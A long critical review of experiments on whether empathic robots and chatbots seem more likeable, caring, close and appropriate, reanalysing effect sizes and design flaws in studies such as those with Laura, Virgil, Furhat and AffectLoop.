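Niculescu and colleagues offer several explanations. The empathic conversations lasted only about 2.3 minutes and the others 1.4, whereas most earlier studies had used at least five minutes. People who imagine losing a bag may also not be upset, in which case the robot has no distress to respond to. The medians for likeability, trust and enjoyment were higher in the empathic group, so a larger experiment might find significant differences. That is a fair point, but a larger experiment might also show that the differences are trivial.

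The paper's abstract mentions that empathy affected ratings of the robot's "receptive behavior" and of ease of interaction, but it does not mention likeability. Someone who read only the abstract would learn of two positive findings about empathy but not that the main predictions had failed. Niculescu and colleagues write that the iCat pilot "showed" that the favoured player saw the robot more as a friend, where Pereira and colleagues had written "suggest". Neither change is a serious error, but several such changes can make a tentative finding sound established.

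### Was the voice more important?

The same 28 people also compared Olivia's normal, fairly high voice with the lower voice of "Cynthia", the same robot with pigtails and a pink band added to its hair. Both versions arranged appointments and gave directions. People rated the higher-voiced robot as more likeable (median 5 against 4, p < .001). They also preferred its behaviour and social skills and enjoyed interacting with it more.

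Niculescu and colleagues conclude that designers should make voice pitch a priority, but their experiment cannot show that pitch matters more than empathy. Everyone heard both voices, so the researchers could compare each person's two ratings. The empathy test compared 14 people with 14 different people, and it would have missed many effects that the voice test could detect. A fair comparison would need the same design for both.

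In a third part of the experiment, the higher-voiced robot told two jokes, one of them a pun about flies and mosquitoes, while the lower-voiced one gave the same information without jokes. The median likeability ratings were again 5 and 4, but this time the difference was not significant, even though the robot with the jokes also had the voice that people had preferred. The medians are too coarse to show how individual ratings shifted. Perhaps some people disliked the jokes enough to cancel the benefit of the voice. The two results are not enough to conclude that the higher voice makes a robot more likeable and that adding jokes removes this effect.

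The voice results also affect how the empathy test can be interpreted. Both groups in that test heard Olivia's higher voice, but the empathic version varied its intonation while the other spoke flatly. If pitch alone can change how much people like a robot, lively intonation might too, even without sympathetic words. The two versions also differed in length, initiative and content, so even a strong preference for the empathic one would not have shown what people liked about it.

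### Neutral, kind or rude

A larger, more recent experiment included a neutral, a kind and a rude robot. Salem and Sumi (2026), in *Embarrassment in HRI*, recruited 96 students in Japan who described themselves as shy. Each student talked with a Furhat robot about five famous paintings, and the robot asked which one they disliked most. Whatever they chose, it expressed surprise and said that, according to its algorithm, that painting was the best.

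It then made one of three remarks. The neutral robot said, "Ok, I got it." The empathic robot said, "But it's okay. Please do not worry about it." The ridiculing robot said that it should not have asked, and that perhaps the student did not know much about art. Facial expressions and tone of voice matched the remark. Thirty-two students received each one, and half of each group saw a human-like face and half an anime-style one. Afterwards the students rated the robot's character, the interaction and their opinion of the robot, with higher scores being better:

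| | Neutral | Empathic | Ridiculing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 80.4 | 75.8 | 63.8 |
| Interaction | 78.5 | 73.7 | 63.0 |
| Opinion | 91.8 | 89.5 | 74.3 |

The empathic robot scored slightly lower than the neutral one on all three measures (character, opinion and interaction), but none of these differences was significant. Both scored significantly higher than the ridiculing robot on character and opinion, but only the neutral robot did so on interaction.

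In this experiment, the neutral robot scored higher on character than the empathic one, with a d of about 0.24. The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.73 in favour of the neutral robot to 0.25 in favour of the empathic one. Empathy could therefore still have a small benefit, but not one as large as the 0.7 estimated for the iCat's companionship ratings, at least for this remark, these students and this measure.

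This may not hold for all empathic robots. The empathy consisted of only two short sentences. It also came from the robot that had just embarrassed people by telling them they had bad taste, so they may not have given it much credit for comforting them. Salem and Sumi also suggest that reassurance can confirm that there was something to be embarrassed about. The neutral robot let the matter drop, which they think suits Japanese norms about confrontation.

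The students may also have needed little comfort. They rated their embarrassment at about 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and their interest and surprise much higher. The lost bag posed a similar difficulty. A chess game is a better setting in this respect because people who care about chess get upset when they lose a queen.

Salem and Sumi see more promise in the empathic remark than their data justify. They say it caused the least embarrassment, and it did have the lowest average on one questionnaire (16.5, against 17.8 for the neutral remark and 18.3 for the ridiculing one). But when students rated embarrassment directly, the ridiculing robot had the lowest average. Neither set of differences was significant (p = .60 and p = .75), so there is no reason to trust one measure over the other.

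On average, women rated the empathic robot's character at 85.5 and the neutral one's at 81.1, while men rated them at 66.1 and 79.7. This is weak evidence that men and women respond differently to empathic robots, because each average comes from only 16 people and Salem and Sumi do not report a significant interaction between gender and the robot's attitude on this measure. In the Singapore experiment, men felt more comfortable with the empathic robot than women did, with a median of 5 against 3. Two small studies with opposite results are a poor basis for designing different robots for men and women.

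In Salem and Sumi's study, the empathic robot scored higher than the ridiculing one on character (d = 0.65) and opinion (d = 0.93), but a neutral robot that showed no sympathy did just as well as the empathic one. The differences therefore seem to reflect how much people dislike ridicule. Without the neutral robot, the study would have looked like a clear success for empathy. The iCat experiment may have a milder form of this problem, because its comparison player watched the robot react happily to his mistakes.

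*Reflecting the Self*, a study of older adults' opinions of assistive robots, also compares an empathic robot with a cold one. This comparison is suitable for studying who prefers warmth, but it can't show whether adding empathy to an ordinary, polite robot makes it more likeable. According to the paper's literature review, studies in healthcare, homes and schools suggest that people do find empathic robots more likeable than neutral ones. But the experiments in Singapore and Japan both included a roughly neutral robot, and neither found a significant difference in liking or general opinion.

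### Looking friendly without responding to anyone

A robot can also seem warm without reacting to anybody's feelings. *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots* (2026) tested how people judge the expressions of Reachy Mini, a small robot with few moving parts. Amusement received the highest average ratings for sociability (5.07) and warmth (5.20), and anger received the lowest (2.66 and 2.29). Overall, people rated positive expressions about half a point more sociable and 0.6 points warmer than negative ones. Whether an expression was positive or negative made no significant difference to how alive the robot seemed.

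This is a problem for experiments in which the empathic robot is also more cheerful. Olivia's empathic version said "Great" and announced good news in a happy voice, while the other version said "Okay". If people had found the empathic version friendlier, its cheerful tone alone could have explained it. A better control would be a robot that is just as cheerful, but at moments unrelated to what the person is going through. The iCat's comparison player saw something close to this, but the robot cheered up whenever things went badly for him rather than at unrelated moments.

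Cheerfulness does not always help, either. In *The Influence of Robot Facial Expression and Inclusion Behavior*, older adults accepted a robot more readily when it looked happy (average score 4.45) than when it looked unhappy (4.12). But the happy expression improved their rapport with the robot in only one of the two interaction styles tested (4.44 for happy, 3.77 for unhappy). In the other style, the difference was not significant (3.74 for happy, 3.88 for unhappy). The effect of a smile thus seems to depend on what else the robot is doing, and we should expect the same of a sympathetic remark.

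Personality can have a similar influence. *Designing Empathetic Companions* (2025) describes open-ended conversations with the social robot Navel, in which the researchers varied how conscientious, extraverted and agreeable it seemed. Agreeableness increased people's trust, enjoyment and ratings of the robot's empathy. Every version was meant to be empathic, so these ratings apparently depend in part on how pleasant the robot is in general. Friendliness and perceived empathy may therefore influence each other, and a study that finds both ratings rising together cannot show which came first.

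Navel's conscientiousness seemed to affect how much people trusted its abilities, but participants still said they wanted to form a relationship with a version that acted distracted.

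## Do people feel closer to an empathic robot, and cared for by it?

Feeling cared for by someone takes more than finding them friendly, since we usually have to think that they care what happens to us. Feeling close to someone takes something more like a relationship, which is a lot to expect with a robot we have just met.

### Cared for by a character on a screen

The early experiments on caring used on-screen characters. In *Computers that care*, Brave, Nass and Hutchinson (2005) distinguished a character's emotion about its own situation (self-oriented) from its emotion about the user's situation (empathic). In a card game against the user, a character shows self-oriented emotion by looking pleased when it wins and empathic emotion by looking pleased when the user wins.

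Brave and colleagues gave characters empathic emotion, self-oriented emotion, both or neither. They also varied whether the pairing was male or female, which made eight groups. Each of the 96 participants met only one version. People found the characters with empathic emotion more likeable, trustworthy and caring, and felt more supported by them. Self-oriented emotion did not have these effects.

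This design helps with a problem in the Singapore experiment, where the empathic receptionist was also livelier. If any display of emotion made a character seem caring, self-oriented emotion should have done so too. The argument isn't conclusive, because a character that celebrates its own good luck may seem self-absorbed, which could cancel any benefit from its liveliness. The experiment might also have missed a smaller effect. If 48 people saw self-oriented emotion and 48 did not, a true d of 0.4 would produce a significant result only about half the time.

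In *Towards Caring Machines*, Bickmore and Picard (2004) studied people from the MIT campus, mostly students, who used an animated on-screen exercise adviser called Laura for a month. For about ten minutes a day, Laura discussed their exercise with them on their home computers, suggested ways around obstacles and asked them to commit to a plan. Thirty-three people completed the month with a "relational" version of Laura that showed caring behaviour, and 27 with a version that gave the same health information without it. For instance, when a user felt too ill to exercise, the relational Laura replied sympathetically and looked concerned.

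By "caring", Bickmore and Picard mean the user's feeling of being cared for, which they explicitly distinguish from authentic caring. They measured it with statements from the Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire about the relationship between a therapist and a patient. Users rated their agreement from 1 to 7, and those with the relational Laura agreed significantly more with four statements. The table paraphrases these and adds effect sizes and two-sided p-values calculated from the published t-values:

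| | t | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laura cares about me, even if she disapproves of what I do | 2.39 | 0.62 | .020 |
| Laura is genuinely concerned about my welfare | 2.19 | 0.57 | .033 |
| Laura likes me | 2.56 | 0.66 | .013 |
| Laura and I trust each other | 2.05 | 0.53 | .045 |

These differences are of medium size and, unlike the iCat's companionship result, all are significant in a two-sided test. None would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests, although the third comes very close. Bickmore and Picard do not report the average ratings, so we can't tell whether users of the relational Laura agreed that she cared about them or only disagreed less strongly than the other users.

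The first three statements also included the words "in her own unique way", which makes it easier to agree without believing that a computer program has feelings. Asked afterwards whether Laura really cared, one user answered, "Yes, as much as a computer can care." Another said no, because "I plugged in a number and she had a script." Both users described Laura accurately, but the first could have agreed with a statement that the second rejected.

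Users also chose how to say goodbye at the end of the month. In the relational group, 69% picked the most sentimental option, which included the words "I'll miss you", compared with 35% of the others. This is a more natural measure than a questionnaire, but choosing a sentimental goodbye took no effort. The relational Laura had also used warm greetings and farewells all month, so users may simply have replied in the same style.

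A bigger difficulty is that the relational Laura did much more than show empathy. She made small talk, talked about herself, pointed out things she had in common with the user and referred to earlier conversations. Her gaze, gestures and distance from the viewer changed as well. One user enjoyed the "little conversations about school, weather, interests" and immediately added that Laura was very caring. For this user, the small talk may have mattered more than any sympathy. Bickmore and Picard acknowledge that further studies would have to test smaller sets of these behaviours.

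The experiment by Brave and colleagues is therefore better evidence about empathy in particular, while the one with Laura shows that a broader set of caring behaviours can make a difference after four weeks of use. *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (2005), a longer paper by Bickmore and Picard, reports 101 users and appears to describe the same experiment with Laura, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

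### Would a physical robot seem more caring?

Laura had no physical body. A robot's body might make people feel more cared for because it is in the room with them, or less so because its plastic face moves stiffly. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) provides some relevant evidence by combining experiments that compared a robot in the room with the same type of robot on a screen or in virtual reality.

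They analysed how human-like people found the robot, how far it seemed to be a real social actor (social presence), and how engaged people were. None of the three differed significantly:

| | Studies | Average r | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 11 | −0.01 | −0.18 to 0.15 |
| Social presence | 9 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 |
| Engagement | 9 | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 |

An r of zero means no difference, and negative values presumably favour the robot in the room. Esterwood and colleagues conclude that robots on screens and in virtual reality are viable alternatives for research. This is fairly convincing for human-likeness, but the intervals for social presence and engagement are too wide to support it, since an r of −0.41 corresponds to a d of about 0.9. The seven studies of social presence that used an ordinary screen had an average r of −0.25, or a d of about 0.5,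 which was also not significant. The results therefore don't rule out that a robot's body affects how socially present it seems.

Esterwood and colleagues also estimate that 64% to 79% of the variation in results, depending on the outcome, reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. A body may therefore matter for some robots or tasks and not for others, in which case we can learn little from the average about a robot that comforts people.

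They did not analyse caring or closeness. Even if they had, their comparison could not have shown whether empathy has the same effect in a robot as in a screen agent. Suppose people rate an empathic screen agent 4 for caring and a non-empathic one 3. If having a body adds one point to both, the ratings become 5 and 4, and the benefit of empathy is unchanged. But if people are more moved by sympathy from something in the room, a body might add two points to the empathic version and one to the other, doubling the benefit. To find out, researchers would need to test empathic and non-empathic versions of both a robot and a screen agent in the same experiment.

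So the main reason to expect the results to carry over to robots is still Reeves and Nass's argument that people respond to social cues without first checking their source. If that is right, sympathy should make a robot seem caring too, but the effect may not be the same size.

### When the robot gets the feeling wrong

A robot that tries to comfort people will sometimes misjudge how they feel. Cramer and colleagues studied this in *Effects of (in)accurate empathy and situational valence on attitudes towards robots* (2010), an experiment that later papers sometimes cite as evidence about closeness. They showed 133 people videos of a robot with a person in a good or bad situation. The robot's response was empathically accurate, neutral or inaccurate. Each participant saw one of the six combinations, so about 22 people saw each one.

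Viewers trusted the robot less when its response didn't match the person's feelings. But in bad situations, they rated the robot's empathic ability higher when it responded as if things were going well.

The questions help to explain this odd result. An appendix to a doctoral thesis by Cramer (2010), *People's responses to autonomous and adaptive systems*, lists the measures for what appears to be the same experiment. The four items on empathic ability included whether the robot was patient, cared for the person, showed interest and "tried to keep the person in the movie from worrying". None of these requires the robot to be right about what the person feels. Viewers may have interpreted the robot's mistake as encouragement, since someone might also respond cheerfully to a friend's bad news to stop the friend from worrying.

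The thesis also lists a separate question about whether the robot's statements matched the person's feelings, which is much closer to cognitive empathy. A viewer could therefore say without contradiction that the robot misread the person and wasn't reliable, but still cared, as we might say of a well-meaning relative. This interpretation is speculative, and the result comes from only about 66 people, the half who saw a bad situation.

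Some later papers say that the experiment also found an effect on closeness, but the published abstract mentions trust and empathic ability, not closeness. Cramer measured closeness with two picture questions, one about how close the viewer thought the person in the film felt to the robot and the other about how close the viewer would feel to it. Cramer averaged the two answers. The mean across all viewers was 2.6, with individual scores from 1 to 6. The appendix does not compare the accurate, neutral and inaccurate robots on closeness, so neither it nor the abstract supports the claim that accurate empathy makes people feel closer to a robot.

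Even if the ratings had differed, neither question measures how close someone feels to a robot after talking to it. For the first, viewers guessed how another person felt, and for the second they predicted how they would feel themselves. The two answers had an alpha of .73, which for two items implies a correlation of about 0.57. Many viewers who thought the person in the film felt close to the robot therefore did not expect to feel the same, and averaging the answers hides this difference.

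The trust result is similarly limited because the viewers risked nothing if the robot was wrong. The abstract also reports that incongruent responses reduced trust, but not whether accurate responses led to more trust than neutral ones.

### Confiding in a robot

*A Robot That Listens* is a better test of closeness because participants talked to the robot about themselves. For example, the robot asked them about their worst memory and whose death in their family would disturb them most. If sympathetic listening can make people feel close to a robot, conversations this personal are a promising way to do it.

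The experiment found no sign that empathy made people feel closer to the robot. The median IOS score was 2 out of 7 for all three versions, and a test on the full IOS scores gave p = .95. A second closeness questionnaire also gave medians of 2. With 20 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate benefit, though probably not a large one.

Tran and colleagues suggest that people needed more time. They took their nine questions from a set of 36 that researchers had used to create closeness between people, so a longer conversation might have worked better. Another possible explanation is that the robot asked people to reveal a great deal but never answered the questions itself, which may have made it seem more like an interviewer than a friend. Tran and colleagues themselves describe mutual disclosure as a way for robots to build relationships.

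People did say more to the more responsive robots. The median number of "utterances" was 249 for the robot that only asked questions, 499.5 for the one that added sounds and 625.5 for the one that also reflected back what it heard. The difference between the first and the last was significant. (The last figure works out at about 70 per question, so these are probably counts of words.)

It is less clear whether people also revealed more about themselves. On the language model's 1-to-3 disclosure scale, the median score for feelings rose from 1.44 to 1.62 to 1.76 across the three versions, but the standard test showed no significant difference for feelings, information or thoughts. Tran and colleagues then tested for the steady increase they had predicted from the least to the most responsive robot. The p-values were .049 for information, .046 for feelings and .212 for thoughts. Testing for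 a predicted order is reasonable, but the results for information and feelings only just reach significance. The abstract's statement that people who met the active-listening robot "exhibited the highest self-disclosures" is stronger than these results support.

Other questionnaires also show little sign of a closer relationship. Trust and social presence did not differ significantly between the versions, and the most responsive robot had the lowest median on both. In interviews, however, people who met that robot generally described the conversation as more natural. One accepted the pauses because the responses were so good. By contrast, someone who met the version that only added sounds found its comments "awkward" and thought it wasn't really paying attention.

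These findings are compatible. A listener who responds well gives us a reason to keep talking, but we can say a lot to a stranger on a train without feeling close to them. Some people might find it easier to confide in a robot because they have no relationship with it to damage. Researchers should therefore ask people how close they feel rather than infer it from long or personal answers.

### Warmth or empathy?

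A recent chatbot experiment did find an effect on closeness. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people type questions to a language model about one of four topics: biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationship advice. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the model to vary its warmth and competence. For the other 57, it varied its cognitive and affective empathy. Each trait had a minimal, medium and maximal level, and participants tried all nine combinations of their group's two traits.

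After every two exchanges, people rated the model and used the IOS scale to show how close they felt to it. Moving from minimal to maximal warmth raised closeness by 0.76 points on average, compared with 0.27 points for the same change in affective empathy and 0.24 for cognitive empathy. All three effects were significant. The difference between the effects of warmth and affective empathy is about 3.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

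We might conclude that people feel closer to a chatbot because it is friendly and that empathy adds little. But the researchers also asked how warm and empathic the model seemed, and the answers show that their instructions did not change each trait equally. The table gives the average change in each rating when a trait went from minimal to maximal:

| Instruction | Perceived warmth | Perceived affective empathy | Perceived cognitive empathy | Closeness |
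|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 2.83 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 0.76 |
| Competence | 0.86 | 0.45 | 1.02 | 0.41 |
| Affective empathy | 1.31 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.32 | not significant | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The instructions to be warm raised perceived warmth by 2.83 points, whereas the instructions to show affective empathy raised perceived affective empathy by only 0.90. Closeness rose by about 0.27 for each point gained in warmth and 0.30 for each point gained in affective empathy, so most of the apparent advantage of warmth disappears when the gains are compared this way. The comparison is crude because each instruction affected several ratings at once.

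The instructions to be warm also increased both kinds of perceived empathy more than the instructions to be empathic did. The instructions to show affective empathy increased perceived warmth more than perceived affective empathy. People evidently do not separate these traits as neatly as the researchers do. A reply such as "that sounds really hard" could raise ratings of both warmth and affective empathy, and it would be difficult to write a reply that showed affective empathy without any warmth.

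Kadambi and colleagues found a clearer difference in trust ratings. Cognitive empathy increased trust by about half a point, but affective empathy had no significant effect. This fits the earlier video experiment, where people trusted a robot less when it misread someone's feelings. In both cases, trust seems to depend on whether the machine understands the person, though people may think it cares even when it doesn't understand them.

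The experiment was also a difficult setting for empathy. About half the participants discussed biology or history, and someone asking how cells divide usually has no distress to respond to. The interactions were short, with only two exchanges before each rating. Empathy still increased closeness, but only by 0.27 points on a seven-point scale. Average closeness to the model was low, at no more than about 2.5 for any type of topic.

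The topic of conversation affected closeness at least as much as the model's personality did. In the half of the experiment that varied warmth and competence, people who discussed relationships or lifestyle rated their closeness at 2.51 on average, while those who discussed biology or history rated it at 1.68. This gap of 0.83 is slightly larger than the effect of raising warmth from minimal to maximal. In the other half, the averages were 2.37 and 1.85. That gap was about twice as large as the effect of either kind of empathy, but it was not quite statistically significant (p = .052).

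## What makes a robot's response seem appropriate?

Suppose someone tells a robot, with a nervous laugh, that she has just failed her driving test. The robot could laugh along, look sad, say "Noted" or ask what went wrong. She might find any of these responses friendly or unfriendly, but she can also judge, more specifically, whether the response suits what she said and how she feels about failing.

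*Emotion Expression in HRI*, a paper on when and why robots should express emotion, draws on research into how people listen to stories. A listener's emotional displays need to be well timed, suitably positive or negative, and of the right strength. People tell worse stories when the displays are unsuitable. The right display also depends on who is listening. In one case, a father did not match his daughter's emotion, and his calm implied that she was overreacting. A friend who stayed equally calm might seem cold. The right response from a robot may therefore depend on whether people see it as a friend, a nurse or a receptionist.

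### A face that copies the reader's emotion

The claim that empathic robots respond more appropriately usually comes from *Playing a Different Imitation Game* (Hegel et al., 2006). In the experiment, people read Little Red Riding Hood aloud to a robot with a movable face. Software measured 20 features of the reader's voice and classified the emotion as happiness, fear or neutral. The robot's face then showed the same emotion.

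The software used a naive Bayes classifier, which compares how well each emotion would explain the sound of the voice:

P(emotion | features) ∝ P(emotion) × P(feature 1 | emotion) × … × P(feature 20 | emotion).

For example, a classifier might use only two features, high pitch and unsteady volume. High pitch might occur in 60% of fearful recordings, 50% of happy ones and 10% of neutral ones, and unsteady volume in 50%, 20% and 10%. If a voice has both features and the three emotions are equally common, multiplying the two rates for each emotion gives 0.30, 0.10 and 0.01. Dividing each product by the sum of all three gives a 73% probability of fear, 24% of happiness and 2% of neutrality, so the robot would look frightened.

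The classifier is "naive" because it treats the features as independent. Someone who shouts usually raises both pitch and volume, so the classifier partly counts the same evidence twice. This can make it overconfident, though its classification may still be correct.

Hegel and colleagues compared two groups, of 17 and 11 people, one of which met the mirroring robot. Their main measure combined ratings of how well the robot's response fitted the situation, how well it recognised the emotion and how human-like it seemed. The mirroring robot scored higher, t(26) = 1.8, but like the iCat's result for companionship, the difference was significant only in a one-sided test (p was about .04 one-sided and .08 two-sided). The effect size was about d = 0.7, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 1.5.

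Including human likeness in the score makes the result harder to interpret, because a face that moves in several ways may well seem more human than one that doesn't, even if it moves at the wrong moments. The higher score could therefore partly reflect a livelier face. At least one later paper also credits the mirroring robot with better timing, but participants did not rate its timing more highly.

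The robot never spoke, so the experiment is evidence about facial responses, not dialogue. Reading a story aloud is also an unusually good setting for mimicry. When a reader puts on a frightened voice for the girl who meets the wolf, we would hope an attentive audience looks frightened. But a patient who is frightened before an operation probably doesn't want the nurse to look frightened too, so responding well to an emotion can mean showing the opposite one.

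### A robot that nods back

In *Real-Time Empathy*, Riek and Robinson (2008) tested a simpler kind of mimicry with Virgil, a robotic chimpanzee head. Six people told Virgil how they had travelled to the laboratory and then described their first memories of Cambridge. A hidden operator made Virgil copy the head and mouth movements of one group, while Virgil moved at random for the other.

People were more satisfied with the mimicking robot, and the published p-value is extremely low. But the test pooled nine answers from each person and treated the 27 answers per group as if they came from 27 people. With three people in each group, there are only 20 ways to divide the six between the two conditions, so a rank test on one score per person cannot give a two-sided p-value below .10. People may also have rated the control robot lower because it behaved strangely, in a way that would bother most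 speakers. One person complained that "the first thing he did was look away from me".

*When my robot smiles at me* (Riek, Paul and Robinson, 2009) compared three versions of the robot Virgil that worked without an operator. One copied all of a person's head movements, another copied only nods, and the third just blinked. Four people met each version. Their satisfaction scores ranged from 15 to 80 on a scale from 0 to 120. The scores did not differ significantly between the groups, but with so few people, only a very large difference could have been significant.

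The interviews are more informative about appropriateness. Three of the four people who met the fully mimicking robot said it responded appropriately, but the fourth thought its movements did not match the conversation. Nobody in the other groups volunteered that the robot's responses were appropriate. One person who met the nodding version said it was never clear whether a movement was a response or "just him moving". This is a basic problem with silent mimicry, because a listener's nod can indicate understanding, agreement or simply being awake, and a robot that copies nods produces them without any of these.

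The robot also depended on people moving their heads. One man who met the nodding version never nodded, but moved his foot 70 times, so the robot had nothing to copy. Another participant, who had shared only happy memories, thought the robot's response would matter more for sad ones. A blank face can hurt after you tell a sad story, whereas after a happy one you still have the happy memory. If this is right, experiments with cheerful or neutral topics may underestimate the value of a fitting response.

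### Choosing the words and the tone

Speech can make a robot's meaning much clearer. To the person who failed her driving test, it might say, "You sound disappointed, especially after so much practice." This is a cognitive statement because it describes what she feels and why. An affective statement would express a feeling in response, such as "Oh no, I'm so sad to hear that."

In the video experiment with 111 people that Morgante and colleagues review, viewers rated the robot's affective statements as more empathic than its cognitive ones. Researchers at Penn State similarly found that affective empathy and sympathy worked best for a chatbot. One of them, Sundar, described the cognitive replies as "almost antiseptic" and suggests that people already expect machines to be thoughtful and detached, so a cognitive reply does little to overcome that stereotype.

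An affective reply may not always be the best choice for a robot. In the chatbot experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, cognitive empathy raised trust but affective empathy did not. People may also need different replies to the same news, depending on whether they want comfort or advice. Designers need not choose between the two kinds of empathy, because one reply can easily express both, for instance by naming the person's disappointment and then expressing sympathy.

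The same words can also sound kind or indifferent depending on the tone. In *Artificial Empathy in Social Robots*, James, Watson and MacDonald (2018) studied how people perceive emotion in a robot's synthetic speech, and concluded that the emotion in the voice should be consistent with both the words and the user's emotional state. These requirements can conflict. A delighted voice is consistent with good news, for example, but might be unsuitable if the listener is still in shock.

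They also emphasise secondary emotions, which are more nuanced than basic ones like happiness and fear. This makes sense for empathy, because a worried or apologetic voice often suits a conversation about somebody's problems better than a plainly sad one. They place emotions on two scales, valence (how pleasant) and arousal (how intense). James, Balamurali and colleagues later applied emotional speech synthesis to healthcare robots.

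IEEE Kerala's *Teach your robots how to show empathy* describes an experiment in which 83% of 58 people preferred a synthetic empathetic voice to a robotic one. That is about 48 people, and we would expect about 29 if they had no preference, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But an expressive voice is also likely to sound more natural, and people may have preferred it for that reason. To isolate empathy, researchers would need to compare the empathetic voice with one that is just as expressive but has the wrong emotion, such as a cheerful voice discussing a painful symptom.

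### Showing that the robot has understood

In conversation, people constantly check that they have understood each other, which the psychologist Herbert Clark calls grounding. Listeners can give weak evidence of understanding by continuing to pay attention or saying "uh huh", and stronger evidence by showing what they took the speaker to mean. If the learner driver says that she stalled twice at a junction, a robot that replies "OK" shows only that it heard something. It would show that it followed the story if it replied, "Twice, with everyone waiting behind you?"

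Arjmand, Nouraei and colleagues (2024), in *Empathic Grounding*, argue that when someone talks about an emotional matter, responding to the emotion is part of showing good evidence that you understood. They tested this with a Furhat robot that interviewed people about a recent episode of pain. A hidden operator chose when the robot asked each question, but a computer generated its responses to the answers.

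In the control condition, the robot kept a neutral face, sometimes nodded, and said something like "Noted." or "OK." In the empathic condition, software read the person's facial expressions while they spoke and sent the two most common emotions, other than neutral, to a language model (GPT-3.5) along with the question and answer. The model estimated how the person felt, chose a facial expression for the robot, decided whether it should nod, and wrote a short reply. The model also had to explain its choices, so the researchers could read the reasons it gave.

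The researchers excluded one of the 18 participants after a technical error, leaving eight in the control group and nine in the empathic group. The empathic robot scored higher on a scale of active and empathic listening (p just under .05; d about 1.1, 95% confidence interval roughly 0 to 2.1). It also scored higher on perceived emotional intelligence and on the bond part of the Working Alliance Inventory, the therapist–patient questionnaire that Bickmore and Picard used for Laura. The difference in the robot's rated responsiveness was not quite significant (p = .079).

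People also answered six single questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Control | Empathic | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the robot | 3.63 | 5.78 | .006 |
| Want to continue working with it | 4.00 | 5.56 | .015 |
| Feel that they understand each other | 3.13 | 4.78 | .036 |
| Satisfied with it | 4.00 | 5.11 | .074 |
| Relationship like a close friend's | 2.88 | 4.22 | .139 |
| Feel that it cares | 3.50 | 5.00 | .200 |

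The empathic robot had a better average on all six measures, but only the difference in liking would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for six tests. Arjmand and colleagues write that satisfaction was also significantly higher, but their own p-value of .074 contradicts this.

The interviews support the ratings. All nine people who met the empathic robot said that it had listened to them, compared with three of the eight who met the control. An exact test on these numbers gives a two-sided p of about .009. One person in the control group "didn't really get the feeling it was listening as much as recording". However, one person who met the empathic robot found most of its responses scripted.

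Although these results are promising, the control robot was very easy to beat. Arjmand and colleagues chose its replies because interviewers give similar ones in mock pain assessments they found online, so the comparison is relevant to clinics. But unlike the control, the empathic robot both showed that it had followed the answer and responded to the feeling. A third robot could have separated these effects by saying "So the pain gets worse at night" in a neutral tone. If people had liked that robot just as much, they would have been responding to understanding and not to sympathy.

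Timing is another possible explanation. Furhat responded after a fixed length of silence, so it often interrupted people who had only paused. Six of the eight people in the control group mentioned interruptions, compared with four of the nine in the empathic group, although both groups used the same equipment. Perhaps people mind an interruption less when the robot expresses sympathy than when it says "OK" while they are describing their pain. If so, better turn-taking might reduce the empathic robot's advantage.

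### Is a smile always good news?

Arjmand and colleagues also examined whether reading people's faces improved the replies. When the robot asked one person about the weather, the person smiled and said "cloudy", and the robot replied, "I'm glad you find joy in it." When the researchers ran the model again without the facial information, it produced "It looks like a cloudy day."

They count the first reply as more accurate empathy, but it is not obviously better. The person might have been smiling because discussing the weather with a robotic head was new to them. In that case, the model detected the smile correctly but misidentified its cause.

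In a more serious example, the robot asked someone whether they had recently had a painful experience, and they smiled and said, "that is correct". The model interpreted the smile as a sign of resilience, and the robot answered, "I appreciate your honesty and strength." Without the facial information, the model would have given the robot a concerned expression and the words "I understand your pain. Take care". People often smile out of politeness when they tell a stranger about something unpleasant, so the concerned reply might have suited this person better.

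The researchers did not ask participants to compare these pairs of replies. The experiment also had no group whose robot used the language model without facial information, so it can't show whether that information helped. A study could test this by giving two robots the same language model and giving only one of them information about the user's emotions.

### Giving a language model the emotions of both sides

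Pang and colleagues made such a comparison with AffectLoop, their system for the Misty II robot. They condition the language model on estimates of emotion, meaning that they add these estimates to the text it receives before each reply, rather than retraining it to recognise emotions.

The estimates for the user come from the dictionary of word scores and from the user's face. If a user says, "My sister passed her exam, but I failed mine," averaging the word scores might make the sentence look neutral, because "passed" and "failed" would partly cancel out. AffectLoop therefore keeps the scores in order, which preserves the drop towards the end.

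The model also receives what the robot last displayed, with its movements sorted into one of six groups, such as "joy/hope" or "understanding/gratitude/relief". If the robot had just celebrated the sister's success with a happy movement, the model would receive that along with the user's bad news.

The instructions explain what each estimate means and tell the model to consider them all and reply as an attentive listener. It might then reply, "That must be hard, especially while your family is celebrating." The model may still use the estimates poorly or ignore them.

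In the five-person pilot, the full system's largest gains over the control were on questions about support. The average rating for praising people when they did something well rose from 4.4 to 5.4 out of 7, and the rating for encouragement rose from 5.4 to 6.2. But people rated the control higher for understanding what they said (5.4 against 5.2), listening actively (5.2 against 5.0) and responding like a human (5.0 against 4.8). The emotional information may therefore have made the robot more encouraging without making it seem more perceptive, though differences of 0.2 mean very little with only five people.

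Pang and colleagues also analysed records of the conversations. They measured alignment by comparing the user's emotional scores with the change in the robot's scores after it replied:

alignment = cos(user's state, change in robot's state).

The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction, −1 if they point in opposite directions and 0 if they are unrelated. Alignment averaged 0.05 for the control and 0.17 for the full system. For valence alone, the robot moved in the user's direction 46% of the time with the control and 60% with the full system.

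A robot scores higher on this measure when it echoes the user's mood, which does not necessarily make its reply better. If someone says "I failed", the answer "You worked hard and you can pass next time" would probably count as moving in the wrong direction because it contains pleasant words, while "That's awful, what a terrible result" would count as aligned. This kind of mimicry is more suitable for people listening to a story such as Little Red Riding Hood than for a frightened patient.

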